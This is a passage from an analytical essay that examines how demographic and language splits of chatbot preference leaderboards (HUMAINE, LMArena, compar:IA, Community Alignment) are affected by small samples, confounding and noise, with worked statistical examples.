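The results from Britain and the United States are better evidence for an age effect. In both countries, Magistral did worse with older raters and Gemini did better, though the raters were different people in separate tournaments. The 22 groups include separate age bands for each country, and partial pooling pulls each band towards the average of all the groups rather than towards the same band in the other country, so it doesn't force the two countries to agree. But Petrova and colleagues chose these two models as examples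 after seeing the results. A fair test would count how many of the 28 models moved in the same direction with age in both countries.

Neither the main paper nor its appendices compare the rank shifts with a chance baseline. The label-shuffling test described earlier would provide one if the whole statistical model, including τ, were refitted after each shuffle. Reusing the original τ would leave too much noise in the estimates from the shuffled votes. The test would take a lot of computing but no new data. Until someone runs it, the conclusion that age matters more than the other two axes is much safer than the figure of 2.8 places.

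Prolific concluded from the earlier release that the demographic differences "were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The published paper goes further, saying that its findings validate the claim that a single overall leaderboard is insufficient. Both conclusions are defensible, because Gemini leads in most of the groups the paper describes, but one large group of Americans prefers another model.

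### Different ages, different topics

Prompt confounding could also produce an age difference, because participants chose their own topics, and people over 55 may have tested the models on different things than people under 35. Sending the same messages to both models makes each comparison fair but doesn't prevent this difference between age groups.

Health and medicine was the most common subject, with 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). Different age groups probably asked about these subjects at different rates, since PRISM's older and younger participants favoured different topics.

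A single topic would have a limited effect. Suppose health accounts for 20% of older people's conversations and 8% of younger people's, and that in both age groups a model wins 60% of comparisons about health and 50% of the rest. Its win rate would be 1.2 points higher among older people. If neighbouring models are 1.1 points apart, that would move it up about one place, not eight. Several topics that favour the same model could have a larger combined effect.

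The data to check this exist, because GPT-4.1 labelled every conversation by subject and type of task after the study. An analyst could compare age groups within health conversations, or weight each group's conversations so that every group has the same mix of topics. Prolific listed analysing how topics interact with demographics among its next steps.

Speed may also affect the rankings by age. Participants watched both answers appear in real time, so they could see which model was faster. If young people are less willing to wait, fast models will do better with them. That would be a real difference in preference, but it might have little to do with the content of the answers, and it could disappear if a provider ran the same model on faster hardware.

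Age may also be a proxy for traits that HUMAINE doesn't adjust for, such as education, gender or experience with chatbots. If experienced users favor Magistral and are mostly young, the age adjustments will include the effect of experience.

### People who belong to several groups

HUMAINE's statistical model is additive, meaning it assumes that being over 55 changes a rater's preferences by the same amount whether the rater is a Democrat or a Republican. If older Democrats liked a language model and older Republicans disliked it, the two effects could cancel out and the age ranking would show nothing unusual.

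Petrova and colleagues test this assumption in an appendix, but only for tie rates. They calculate how often each combination of two characteristics, such as age and politics, should produce a tie if the effects add up, and compare this with the actual rate. The difference is called an interaction. Interactions account for 7% of the variation between combinations of age and politics in the United States and 35% in Britain. The largest figure is 50%, for politics and ethnicity in Britain.

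Those percentages don't allow for noise. A typical combination of two characteristics has 400 to 650 observations, so with a tie rate of about 11%, sampling error alone would typically move the combination's rate by 1.2 to 1.6 points. The average interactions in the American data are between 0.4 and 1.0 points, so noise could easily account for them. The largest British interaction is 8.5 points, but some British combinations have very few observations. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, account for only 26, which gives their tie rate a standard error of about six points.

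The appendix therefore gives little evidence for interactions in tie rates. It gives no evidence for or against interactions in model preferences, because two groups can declare ties equally often and still have opposite preferences.

Estimating those interactions would take far more data. With 400 to 650 comparisons, each model appears in only 29 to 46, and its win rate has a margin of error of about 14 to 17 points. When the researchers combine all three axes, the median combination has 105 observations, or seven to eight per model. They sensibly cite the risk of fitting noise as one reason for keeping the model additive. As a result, HUMAINE can rank models for Americans over 55 and for Hispanic Americans, but not reliably for Hispanic Americans over 55.

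### Older raters call more ties

Raters aged 18 to 34 chose a tie for overall winner in 9.7% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 or over. This difference is much less likely to be noise than the rank shifts, because the votes aren't divided among 28 models. Each age band has about 3,700 to 5,300 comparisons across the two countries, so the difference of 2.8 percentage points is about four standard errors.

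Closer contests also probably don't explain why older raters tied more often. Adaptive pairing ran separately in each stratum, so older raters may have seen more evenly matched models, which tie more often. But if both age groups had the same tendency to tie, and older raters tied 12.5% of the time on perfectly matched pairs, Davidson's formula implies that younger raters would tie 9.7% of the time only if one model in their typical pair won about five out of six decided votes. TrueSkill's pairing avoids such unequal matches.

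For task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while for communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. Older people may also ask about things that most models handle equally well.

HUMAINE uses the same tie parameter for every age group, so its statistical model doesn't represent the difference in how often younger and older raters declare ties. The effect on rankings should be small. If raters prefer a model two to one when they don't declare a tie, its win rate is 65.1% with the younger group's share of ties and 64.6% with the older group's.

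### Newer models on the leaderboard

Prolific has continued to add models since the study. According to VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in three of the four specific categories in a test with 26,000 users. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports a total of nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models by the end of 2025.

According to VentureBeat, the 69% is how often Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for trust, ethics and safety across demographic subgroups, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is not the share of people who trusted the model. It also can't be a simple count of the 22 groups, since 15 of them would be 68% and 16 would be 73%. It is more likely the probability of being the best model, which the leaderboard reports for each question.

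The probability of ranking first can rise sharply after a small improvement. With one close rival, a lead of only half a standard error gives a 69% chance of being first. HUMAINE's data are also weakest on trust, because raters in the original study called a tie 65% of the time. That left each stratum with only about 650 to 920 decided votes, or around two per pair of models. In the 27-model release, Grok 3 led slightly on trust, and Prolific advised readers to interpret the lead with caution.

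Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* says that the pool of raters now also includes people from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, although the 22 core groups are still British and American. The version of the data that Khalaf and colleagues used in early 2026 had 33 models and 174,000 votes. If each comparison still produced five votes, that is about 35,000 comparisons for 528 pairs of models, or 66 per pair. The original study had 63 per pair, so the number of votes has roughly kept pace with the number of models, but the split rankings have not become much more precise.

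## LMArena: rankings by the language of the prompt

Unlike HUMAINE, LMArena publishes nothing about its raters, so researchers split its votes by the language of the prompt. Some models rank differently from one language to another, but the most striking examples are based on very few votes, and the differences may have little to do with the people who speak each language.

### What a prompt's language can reveal

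Most of these analyses use the same release, which contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), each vote comes with the conversation, its automatically detected language (one of 126), and categories such as mathematics or creative writing.

Polish prompts might produce a different ranking from English ones because Polish speakers want different things from a chatbot, because they use the site for different tasks, or because some models write better Polish than others. The last reason alone could lead a bilingual person with the same taste in both languages to prefer Claude in English and Gemini in Polish.

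A Slovene arena shows how much a model's skill in one language can affect its ranking. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes GaMS3, a Slovene model built on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Visitors to the arena ranked GaMS3 above Gemma 3 12B, which came 25th. The same Slovene-speaking public judged both models, so differences between populations can't explain the gap. Zlatorog, another model specialised for Slovene, came 23rd with a win rate of 45.2%, against 42.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Each of these two models had fewer than 170 votes, so the difference between them is well within the noise, and the paper warns that scores based on few votes can mislead.

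Analysts can partly control for differences in task by using LMArena's category labels to compare languages within mathematics or within creative writing. They can't separate voters' tastes from the models' skill in each language from the votes alone. That would take a different design, such as asking bilingual people to judge the same models in both of their languages.

The model that wins on Polish prompts is a sensible choice for someone who wants a chatbot for Polish, whatever the cause of its lead. But the cause matters when researchers treat a ranking by language as evidence of what different peoples value.

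### The most contested pairs

Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 of the 53 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so even this large dataset has few votes per pair outside English:

| Prompt language | Votes | Average votes per pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 |

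To find the pairs that divide the languages most, they calculate a reversal rate. For a given pair of models, they record which model most votes favour in each language. They then imagine drawing two languages at random, with each language's chance equal to its share of the votes. The reversal rate is the probability that the two languages have opposite majorities. The five highest rates range from 42% to 47%:

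| Models | English votes | Polish | Russian | Chinese | Languages that prefer the first model | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 | Polish, Russian, Chinese | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 | Polish, Russian, Chinese | 45% |
| Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 | English | 44% |
| o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 | English | 42% |
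| Qwen3 30B and Sonnet 3.7 | 64 | 20 | 8 | 10 | Polish, Chinese | 42% |

These rates sound like a measure of how strongly the languages disagree, but they depend only on which side each language is on and how many votes it has. If the languages that prefer one of the models supply a share s of the pair's votes, then

reversal rate = 2s(1 − s)

For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, English supplies 54 of the 86 votes, so s is 63% and the rate is 47%. The formula reproduces all five published figures. It can't exceed 50%, and it gives the same result whether a language prefers a model by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10. (The paper's definition requires the two languages to be different, but its figures fit only if the same language can come up twice. Excluding repeats would raise the first pair's rate to 85%.)

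English accounts for 71% of all votes, so a typical pair scores about 42% when the result in English is the opposite of the result in the other three languages. Four of the five pairs in the table have this split. The rates are therefore high mainly because English differed from the other languages, and they don't measure the size of the difference.

### A majority of five votes

The Chinese preference for Gemini 2.0 Flash over Opus 4 comes from five votes. Suppose that in every language, 55% of voters actually prefer Opus. Gemini still gets a majority of five votes if it wins three, four or all five of them. The probability of this is

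10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ = 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018 = 0.41

So the Chinese votes would favour the wrong model 41% of the time. The votes in other languages are only somewhat more reliable. The 17 Polish votes would favour Gemini 34% of the time, and the ten Russian votes would favour it 26% of the time and split evenly another 23%. Even the 54 English votes would favour Gemini 19% of the time.

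Under these conditions, at least one of the four languages would have a different majority from the others about 80% of the time, even though voters in every language have the same preferences. English would be the only language with a different majority about 10% of the time. Both figures assume that a coin toss settles exact ties.

The five pairs are also the most extreme of 253. If every language preferred the same model by 55 to 45, English would still differ from every other language in about 8% of pairs, given the average number of votes per pair. If a quarter of the 253 pairs were that close, about five would show this pattern by chance, which is roughly the number in the table.

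The reversals may still be real, and Gemini 2.0 Flash may well be relatively better outside English, as Khalaf and colleagues suggest. But with 54 votes in English and 32 in the other languages, a gap would have to be about 31 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The design effect would make the result even less certain.

The researchers could easily improve the analysis by publishing each language's win rate, with a margin of error, beside the reversal rate. Better still, they could use half of the votes to pick the most contested pairs, then check whether voters using different languages still disagree in the other half.

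### Mixtures of models instead of rankings

Khalaf and colleagues use the reversals to motivate choosing models by lottery instead of ranking them. A lottery gives each model a probability of being selected, and its win rate against an opponent is the average of its models' win rates, weighted by those probabilities. A maximal lottery is one that no opponent beats more than half the time. The idea dates from the 1960s, and such a lottery exists even when preferences are circular and no single model beats all the others.

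In the first section's example with three models, the preferred model in each pair wins 80% of the time. English speakers rank the models 1, 2, 3, so the maximal lottery always selects model 1. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so the lottery selects each model a third of the time. Against any opponent, the model selected for Spanish speakers is then equally likely to be identical to the opponent, to win 80% of the time or to win 20% of the time, which gives the lottery an average win rate of 50%.

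Pooling the two groups makes the result very sensitive to their relative sizes. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the maximal lottery always selects model 1. If they cast 49% and everyone's preferences stay the same, it selects models 1 and 3 almost half the time each and model 2 about 1% of the time. When the lottery selects only model 1, Spanish speakers get that model even though they prefer model 3 to it in 80% of comparisons.

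A robust lottery instead protects the worst-off group. In its strictest form, it maximises the worst-group win rate, which is the lowest of the lottery's win rates against its toughest opponent in each group.

| Lottery | Win rate among English speakers | Win rate among Spanish speakers | Worst-group win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Each model a third of the time | 30% | 50% | 30% |
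| Model 1 two-thirds of the time, model 2 one-third | 40% | 40% | 40% |

(Each win rate is against the toughest opponent for that group. It can't exceed 50%, because an opponent could always copy the lottery.)

The last row is the robust lottery. Among Spanish speakers, its toughest opponents include model 3, which it beats in ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40% of comparisons. Among English speakers, its toughest opponent is model 1, which it beats in ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 20% = 40%. The lottery includes model 2, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it, because model 2 beats model 3, the only opponent that Spanish speakers prefer to model 1.

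The parameter ρ sets how large a shift in the mix of groups the lottery guards against. When ρ is 0, the lottery relies on the observed mix and is an ordinary maximal lottery. A value of 0.1 guards against up to 10% of the total weight moving from some groups to others. When ρ is 1, the lottery protects every group, however small.

A robust lottery is an odd way to handle language differences, since a chatbot provider can detect the language of each prompt. In the example, the provider could give model 1 to English speakers and an equal mixture to Spanish speakers, and both groups would get 50%. It makes more sense for characteristics that a provider doesn't know and shouldn't ask about, such as ethnicity.

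Lotteries have one advantage over rankings on a crowded leaderboard. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding weaker copies of a model to a lottery does not change the other models' probabilities, whereas each extra version of a popular model can push its rivals down a place in a ranking.

On LMArena's votes, the ordinary maximal lottery selects only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divides its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. No single model seems to suit all four languages, because a model that beat every rival in every language would receive all of the robust lottery's probability.

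But noise would almost always produce a mixture too. Suppose one model truly wins 60% of comparisons against each of its 22 rivals in every language. With ten Chinese votes per pair, each rival would have about a 17% chance of winning a majority against it. The model would therefore appear to lose to at least one rival in Chinese about 98% of the time.

The paper also proves a limit on how much performance a lottery can lose through sampling error, but the proof assumes that each group's preferences are known exactly and that only the group sizes are uncertain. With LMArena's 37,109 votes, each language's share is accurate to within two or three percentage points, but the estimate of which of two particular models its voters prefer may rest on ten votes.

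### Testing the mixtures on held-out votes

Khalaf and colleagues therefore also calculated each lottery from 80% of the votes and measured its win rates on the other 20%, with 200 resamples to estimate the uncertainty. As ρ increased, the groups with the lowest win rates did better on the held-out votes, while those with the highest did slightly worse.

The same thing happened with HUMAINE's votes when the raters were grouped by ethnicity, so the result doesn't depend on using language as a proxy. The paper plots the improvements for both datasets but doesn't state their size in the text.

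On LMArena, a lottery's overall win rate was lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to choose it, by about 6 percentage points when ρ was 0 and about 2 points when ρ was 1. The ordinary maximal lottery (ρ = 0) had the larger gap because it fit chance patterns in the first set of votes more closely, and those patterns did not recur in the held-out votes.

These results are better evidence than the reversal rates. The contested pairs were listed because their results were the most extreme, and the same votes were then used as proof. The lotteries had to be fixed before the test, so a chance run of Chinese votes for Gemini 2.0 Flash would improve the result only if Chinese votes in the held-out set also favoured that model. The test also covers all the models at once instead of a few selected pairs.

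Even so, the held-out gains don't prove that the groups have different preferences. A smaller gap between the two sets of votes shows that a lottery is more stable, but not that people prefer it. If the win rate fell from 50% to 45% on the original votes and from 44% to 43% on the held-out votes, the gap would shrink from 6 points to 2 even though the lottery became slightly worse.

A mixture of models can also look better than a single model in a small test because its score averages over more votes. A fifth of the Chinese votes is 513, or about two for each pair of models. If a single model were as good as each of its 22 rivals, at least one rival would almost certainly win both votes against it. A mixture of four models averages over about eight votes per rival, so such extreme results are rarer. If the test scores each model or mixture against its toughest opponent in the held-out votes,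 the mixture would have a higher worst-group win rate even if all four languages had identical preferences.

Another experiment in the paper makes this explanation more plausible. It uses about 24,000 votes from Search Arena, where people compare chatbots that can search the web. The gap between the original and held-out votes also narrowed there, whether the researchers grouped votes by language or by the user's purpose, such as looking up a fact or getting a recommendation. Robust lotteries may work partly because spreading the probability over several good models is a sensible precaution with noisy data, however one groups the votes.

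Shuffling the language labels would help separate the two explanations. If the robust lottery improved the worst-group win rate just as much with random groups of the same sizes, the gain would have nothing to do with language. A stricter test would also keep each person's votes together, because a random split can put them on both sides and make the held-out set too similar to the original. LMArena's data don't allow this, but HUMAINE's might. If HUMAINE's vote counts include all five judgments a participant gives on one comparison, keeping those together would be especially important.

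### Rankings from 50 votes

Moondra and colleagues divided the same LMArena release much more finely. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings for languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these, leaving out any group with fewer than 50 votes. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings. Grok 4 fell to last of 52 models in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

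They conclude that people who share a language mostly agree, and that pooling the votes hides this agreement. Their main evidence is that scores are much more spread out within languages than in the overall ranking, and that the per-language rankings predict votes with much more confidence.

Small groups would produce both results even if language made no difference. In a group with 50 votes and 52 models, the average model is in about two comparisons. A model that wins both gets the highest score the software allows, and one that loses both gets the lowest. The scores are therefore extremely spread out, and they predict the votes very well because they were fitted to those same votes. Such confident predictions would often be wrong on held-out votes.

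Moondra and colleagues show that such a ranking can be based on very little data. On Italian prompts for creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick beat a version of GPT-4.1, and o3 beat an Amazon Nova model. Nobody compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second, but the software still ranked all four, with Llama first and GPT-4.1 last. The researchers also compare their language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores are less spread out. That comparison is fair only if the random groups are as small as the language groups.

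A set of five rankings reportedly covers over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A set covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gave the winner a high enough probability of winning. This standard is easy to meet. Any ranking with widely spaced scores, combined with the same ranking in reverse, covers every vote, because one of the two will give a high probability to whichever model wins. High coverage by a small set of rankings is therefore not evidence that voters fall into a few groups with shared tastes.

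Grok 4's last place may still reflect a real weakness in Arabic or Hebrew. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many Afro-Asiatic votes involved Grok 4 and whether it also did badly in votes not used in the ranking.

### Two leaderboards in French

LMArena and the French government both publish rankings for French, so readers can compare two groups of voters who use the same language.

On 16 October 2025, the French page of LMArena's *Text Arena* ranked 150 models from 45,352 votes. OpenAI's o3, which scored 1495 from 635 votes, shared first place with a version of Claude Opus 4.1. By 21 December, the page ranked 178 models from 52,096 votes. A model from the Chinese company Baidu led with a score of 1503 from only 179 votes. Its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 38th, and 27 models had first place within their range of possible ranks.

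The December copy omits the models' names but shows their makers and vote counts. No OpenAI model with at least 635 votes ranked higher than 21st, so o3 must have fallen about 20 places in two months if the site kept its earlier votes. The number of French votes rose by only 15% in that time, so a change in French speakers' tastes probably doesn't explain the fall. New models probably contributed. The December ranking also wasn't adjusted for the style of the answers, and if the October one was, the change of method could account for some of the fall.

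The margins follow the square-root rule from the section on sample sizes. On the Elo scale, a model with c votes should have a 95% margin of about 681/√c points. The formula gives ±51 for the Baidu model, and LMArena reports ±47. An undated copy of the overall leaderboard on CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* shows a version of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, with about 12,000 votes and a margin of ±6, as the formula predicts. The close match suggests that LMArena doesn't adjust its margins for the design effect.

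These are old results for such a crowded leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows the site still adding new models in late October 2026.

The French government's arena, compar:IA, has collected far more votes in French than LMArena. By 7 February 2026, it had over 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the site. Visitors compare two anonymous models, as on LMArena, but can also react to individual messages. Both votes and reactions count towards the ranking.

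An early version of the ranking put Mistral Medium 3.1 ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. The French school aivancity criticised the exercise on its blog as more participatory than rigorous. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes the site's ranking of 112 models on 16 June 2026. A model released in December 2025 was first, but its range extended down to about eighth place. Second was a Mistral model released in August 2025, probably Medium 3.1, which came out that month.

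The two sites ranked different sets of models six months apart, so individual places are hard to compare. But most of the large companies appear in a similar order:

| Maker | Its best model on LMArena in French, December 2025 (of 178) | Its best model on compar:IA, June 2026 (of 112) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5th | 2nd |
| Alibaba | 7th | 7th |
| Anthropic | 8th | 6th |
| OpenAI | 12th | 18th |
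| DeepSeek | 15th | 16th |
| Cohere | 72nd | 43rd |
| Meta | 99th | 63rd |

Anthropic and Alibaba swap places, as do OpenAI and DeepSeek, but both swaps are well within the margins of error. Mistral ranks high on both sites, which fits the idea that a French company's models are good at French. Its rank could also have other causes, because neither ranking shows how the same models did in other languages at the same time.

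The way answers look may affect these rankings too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive French votes from compar:IA and estimates the effects of formatting, length and wording together. Many of these effects overlap. For example, long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so a study that measured only length could attribute the effect of formatting to length. Nearly all compar:IA votes concern French conversations, so they can't show whether French speakers care more about these features than other people do.

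compar:IA is open about its limits. As the *compar:IA* paper explains, the site doesn't ask visitors for their age, occupation or education, so it can't weight the votes to match the French population. It attracts people who are already interested in AI, and schools use it heavily. More than 1.5 million students were expected to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. Its focus on the French language may also encourage more questions about French culture than people would normally ask a chatbot. Because the site publishes the conversations, visitors tend to avoid confidential work.

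Some of the differences between models may come from how the site ran them. It originally gave open models no system prompt (instructions for how a chatbot should behave), while proprietary models usually had one built in. Some providers may also have run compressed versions of open models without saying so. The ranking still includes votes from that period, since it uses all votes collected since October 2024.

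The site is now expanding to other European languages, beginning with Danish, and aims for tens of thousands of votes in each. If 20,000 votes were spread evenly over the 104 models it offered in February 2026, each model would be in about 385 comparisons, with a margin of about ±35 points. That would be enough to separate good models from poor ones, but the order of the leaders would remain uncertain. The team is also considering asking visitors for optional details about themselves, such as how familiar they are with AI. Even a few broad categories would allow comparisons between groups who write in the same language.

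## Community Alignment: the same responses judged in five countries

Having every group judge the same answers to the same questions removes prompt confounding, which LMArena's votes can't rule out. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran such a survey with 3,000 people in each of five countries. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which makes the Llama models. They also released Community Alignment, a separate dataset of human choices.

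### Sixty questions with four answers each

The polling company YouGov recruited the participants in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each national sample matched the adult population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Each participant saw 20 prompts picked at random from a set of 60 and chose the best of four answers to each. About 1,000 people per country judged each prompt. The share of a country's participants who chose a given answer has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the difference between two countries' shares has a margin of about four.

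The prompts cover everyday uses of chatbots, such as asking for productivity tips, a wedding toast or a summary of who the Normans were. Professionals translated the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, except for a few that made little sense abroad, such as one about an American university entrance test. Half of the Indian participants read the prompts and answers in Hindi and half in English, according to their preference.

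To decide how the answers should differ, the researchers first ran a smaller study in which about 200 people per country judged some answers and wrote others. Two contrasts stood out: traditional values (religion, family, authority) versus secular-rational ones, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found these to be the main dimensions of difference in the World Values Survey.

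For each prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote several short answers with different perspectives on one dimension. The researchers picked one answer for each end of the dimension and one they labelled "balanced". The fourth option was Llama's default answer, written without any instruction about values. In 70% of these sets of four, the answers differ on an Inglehart–Welzel dimension, and in the rest they differ on gender roles or individualism.

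### How often each country chose the default

Countries differ most clearly in how often people chose the default answer. The last column of the table converts this share into a win rate against a single alternative, using the Bradley–Terry formula for four answers and assuming the other three are equally popular.

| Country | Chose the default | Implied win rate against one alternative |
|---|---|---|
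| United States | 61% | 82% |
| Italy | 53% | 77% |
| France | 51% | 76% |
| Brazil | 45% | 71% |
| India | 35% | 62% |

The 26-point gap between the United States and India is too large to be noise. Even if each person's choices counted as a single observation, its margin of error would be only about 2.5 points.

Part of the gap could come from careless answering. Someone who clicks at random picks the default 25% of the time, so random clicking pulls a country's share towards 25%. But if attentive Indians chose the default as often as Americans did, 72% of Indian participants would have to be clicking at random to bring the share down to 35%. That is hard to believe, although a smaller number may have widened the gap. Translation could also contribute, since Americans read the original text and most of the others read translations. Comparing Indians who read English with those who read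 Hindi would help test this, although the two halves probably differ in education too.

If the gap does reflect taste, the difference between countries is large but does not reverse the preference. The default was more popular than the average alternative in all five countries, so the same one of the four kinds of answer might well rank first everywhere. Preferences could still reverse on individual prompts, but an average over 60 prompts would hide this.

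### Values within and between countries

Zhang and colleagues focused more on which values people preferred. They used two dimensions, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. They scored a secular-rational or self-expression answer as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's choices on each dimension. In every country, the scores clustered around the middle and spread widely on both sides. The distributions were so similar that the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. The researchers show this in plots but give no effect size or interval for it in the text.

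They suggest this is because the prompts are everyday ones. The World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride, and people in countries that disagree about those topics may still want the same kind of productivity tips.

The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which removes 61% of American choices and 35% of Indian ones. The default was usually a self-expression or secular-rational answer, so Americans who liked such answers would often have chosen it, and the score omits those choices. If the default always counted as 1 on the self-expression scale and all other choices averaged 0.5 in both countries, including the default would raise the American average to 0.805 and the Indian average to 0.675, a gap of 0.13 where the main analysis would show none.

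That calculation has the opposite problem, because people may have chosen the default for its clarity rather than its values. Zhang and colleagues also plot the scores with the default included, and these lean towards self-expression, but many people in every country still score on the survival side. The claim that countries barely differ therefore applies only to choices among the three prepared answers.

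The spread within each country also includes a lot of noise. Participants saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Without the default choices, the average American has fewer than three choices left per dimension. If everyone picked among the three prepared answers at random, scores based on three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, so some people would look firmly traditional and others firmly secular even though nobody had a stable preference.

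Scoring each person twice, on two halves of their prompts, can separate stable differences from noise. If people who look traditional on one half also look traditional on the other, the differences are stable. The survey's 15,000 participants are plenty for this test, even with so few choices each.

### The range of answers from 21 models

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. On the survey answers, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

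In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both dimensions, and the researchers conclude that models fail to represent much of the population.

The 41% is weak evidence for that conclusion because people's scores are so noisy. If someone chose randomly among the prepared answers three times, 17 of the 27 possible outcomes would average at least 0.5. The chance of averaging at least 0.5 on both dimensions is (17/27)², or 40%. So if the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5, random choices would produce nearly the same figure. The models' scores are much less noisy because they average over all the prompts.

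The scoring may also make the models look more extreme than they are. The judge has to pick the more secular of two answers and rarely records a tie. A model that is always slightly more secular than the balanced answer therefore gets the same top score as one that is always much more secular.

Counting how often a model offers each kind of answer gives stronger evidence that models lack variety. When the researchers sampled four answers from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was a survival answer only 30% of the time, averaged across models. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in one go raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could write such answers but rarely did by default. Zhang and colleagues call this way of prompting negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes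 another of the same kind less likely.

The values the models expressed also depended on the language. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese were a little more varied than those in English, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. This complicates rankings by prompt language, because Hindi and English speakers who ask the same model the same question may be judging answers that express different values.

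Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages may be out of date.

### Why similar answers hide different preferences

Two groups of raters can disagree strongly about something and still give every model the same win rate if the models' answers never differ on that point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both models give secular answers, the raters' votes can't show that disagreement.

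The numbers below are invented. Model A always gives a secular answer, and model B sometimes gives a spiritual one. When B's answer is spiritual, 80% of a secular group prefer A, but only 30% of a religious group do. When both answers are secular, 55% of each group prefer A because it writes more clearly. If B gives a spiritual answer in a share q of comparisons, the win rates for A are

secular group: 55% × (1 − q) + 80% × q

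religious group: 55% × (1 − q) + 30% × q

The gap between the groups is therefore 50 points multiplied by q.

| Comparisons with a spiritual answer | A's win rate, secular group | A's win rate, religious group | Gap | Judgments per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 30% | 50 points | about 16 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 25 points | about 63 |
| 15% | 58.8% | 51.3% | 7.5 points | about 700 |
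| 4% | 56% | 54% | 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 0% | 55% | 55% | none | no number is enough |

The groups' preferences are the same in every row, but the religious group favours B only when more than a fifth of comparisons include a spiritual answer. Halving that share quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect the gap between the groups. The 4% row is the most realistic for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. If 4% of answers are traditional, a set of four contains at least one about 15% of the time. With traditional answers that rare, detecting the gap would take nearly four times as many judgments per group as HUMAINE collected from its largest stratum for all 28 models combined.

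If two released models give the same kind of answer, both groups should rank them the same way, and a leaderboard that shows a small gap between the groups is correct. This doesn't mean that the groups want the same things, because they could disagree as soon as a new model gives different answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far this problem affects PRISM. They replaced PRISM's raters with a GPT-4o judge that applied a fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. They trained Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models with the originals. If the answers varied enough, training on the most traditional ones should have made the models noticeably more traditional.

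Llama 3.3 70B, trained with a common method called direct preference optimisation, won 53% of comparisons when the choices came from PRISM's original answers and 82% when they came from negatively correlated answers to the same prompts. Across all four values, both sizes of Llama and all four training methods, win rates never exceeded 65% with PRISM's answers but reached 96% with the more varied answers.

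Real raters are much less consistent than this judge. Even a judge with a single fixed preference shows up only weakly in PRISM's choices, so a moderate difference between religious and non-religious raters would be very hard to find. Some of PRISM's apparent agreement between groups may therefore come from its models. But the experiment covers only two dimensions of values, and PRISM's raters could still disagree about other qualities, such as length or tone.

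### From prepared answers to a ranking of models

The survey has the opposite limitation. It can't rank models, because Llama generated all four answers to every prompt and only the default resembles what Llama's users would normally see. It does reveal preferences that a leaderboard would miss, because people choose among answers that released models rarely give.

A researcher could connect the two by measuring how often each released model gives each kind of answer, then weighting a group's preferences by those frequencies, as in the table above. This would only predict a win rate, and the prediction could be wrong because real answers also differ in accuracy, length and style, which the survey tried to keep similar. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who is grieving may care more about faith than someone imagining grief.

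### The Community Alignment dataset

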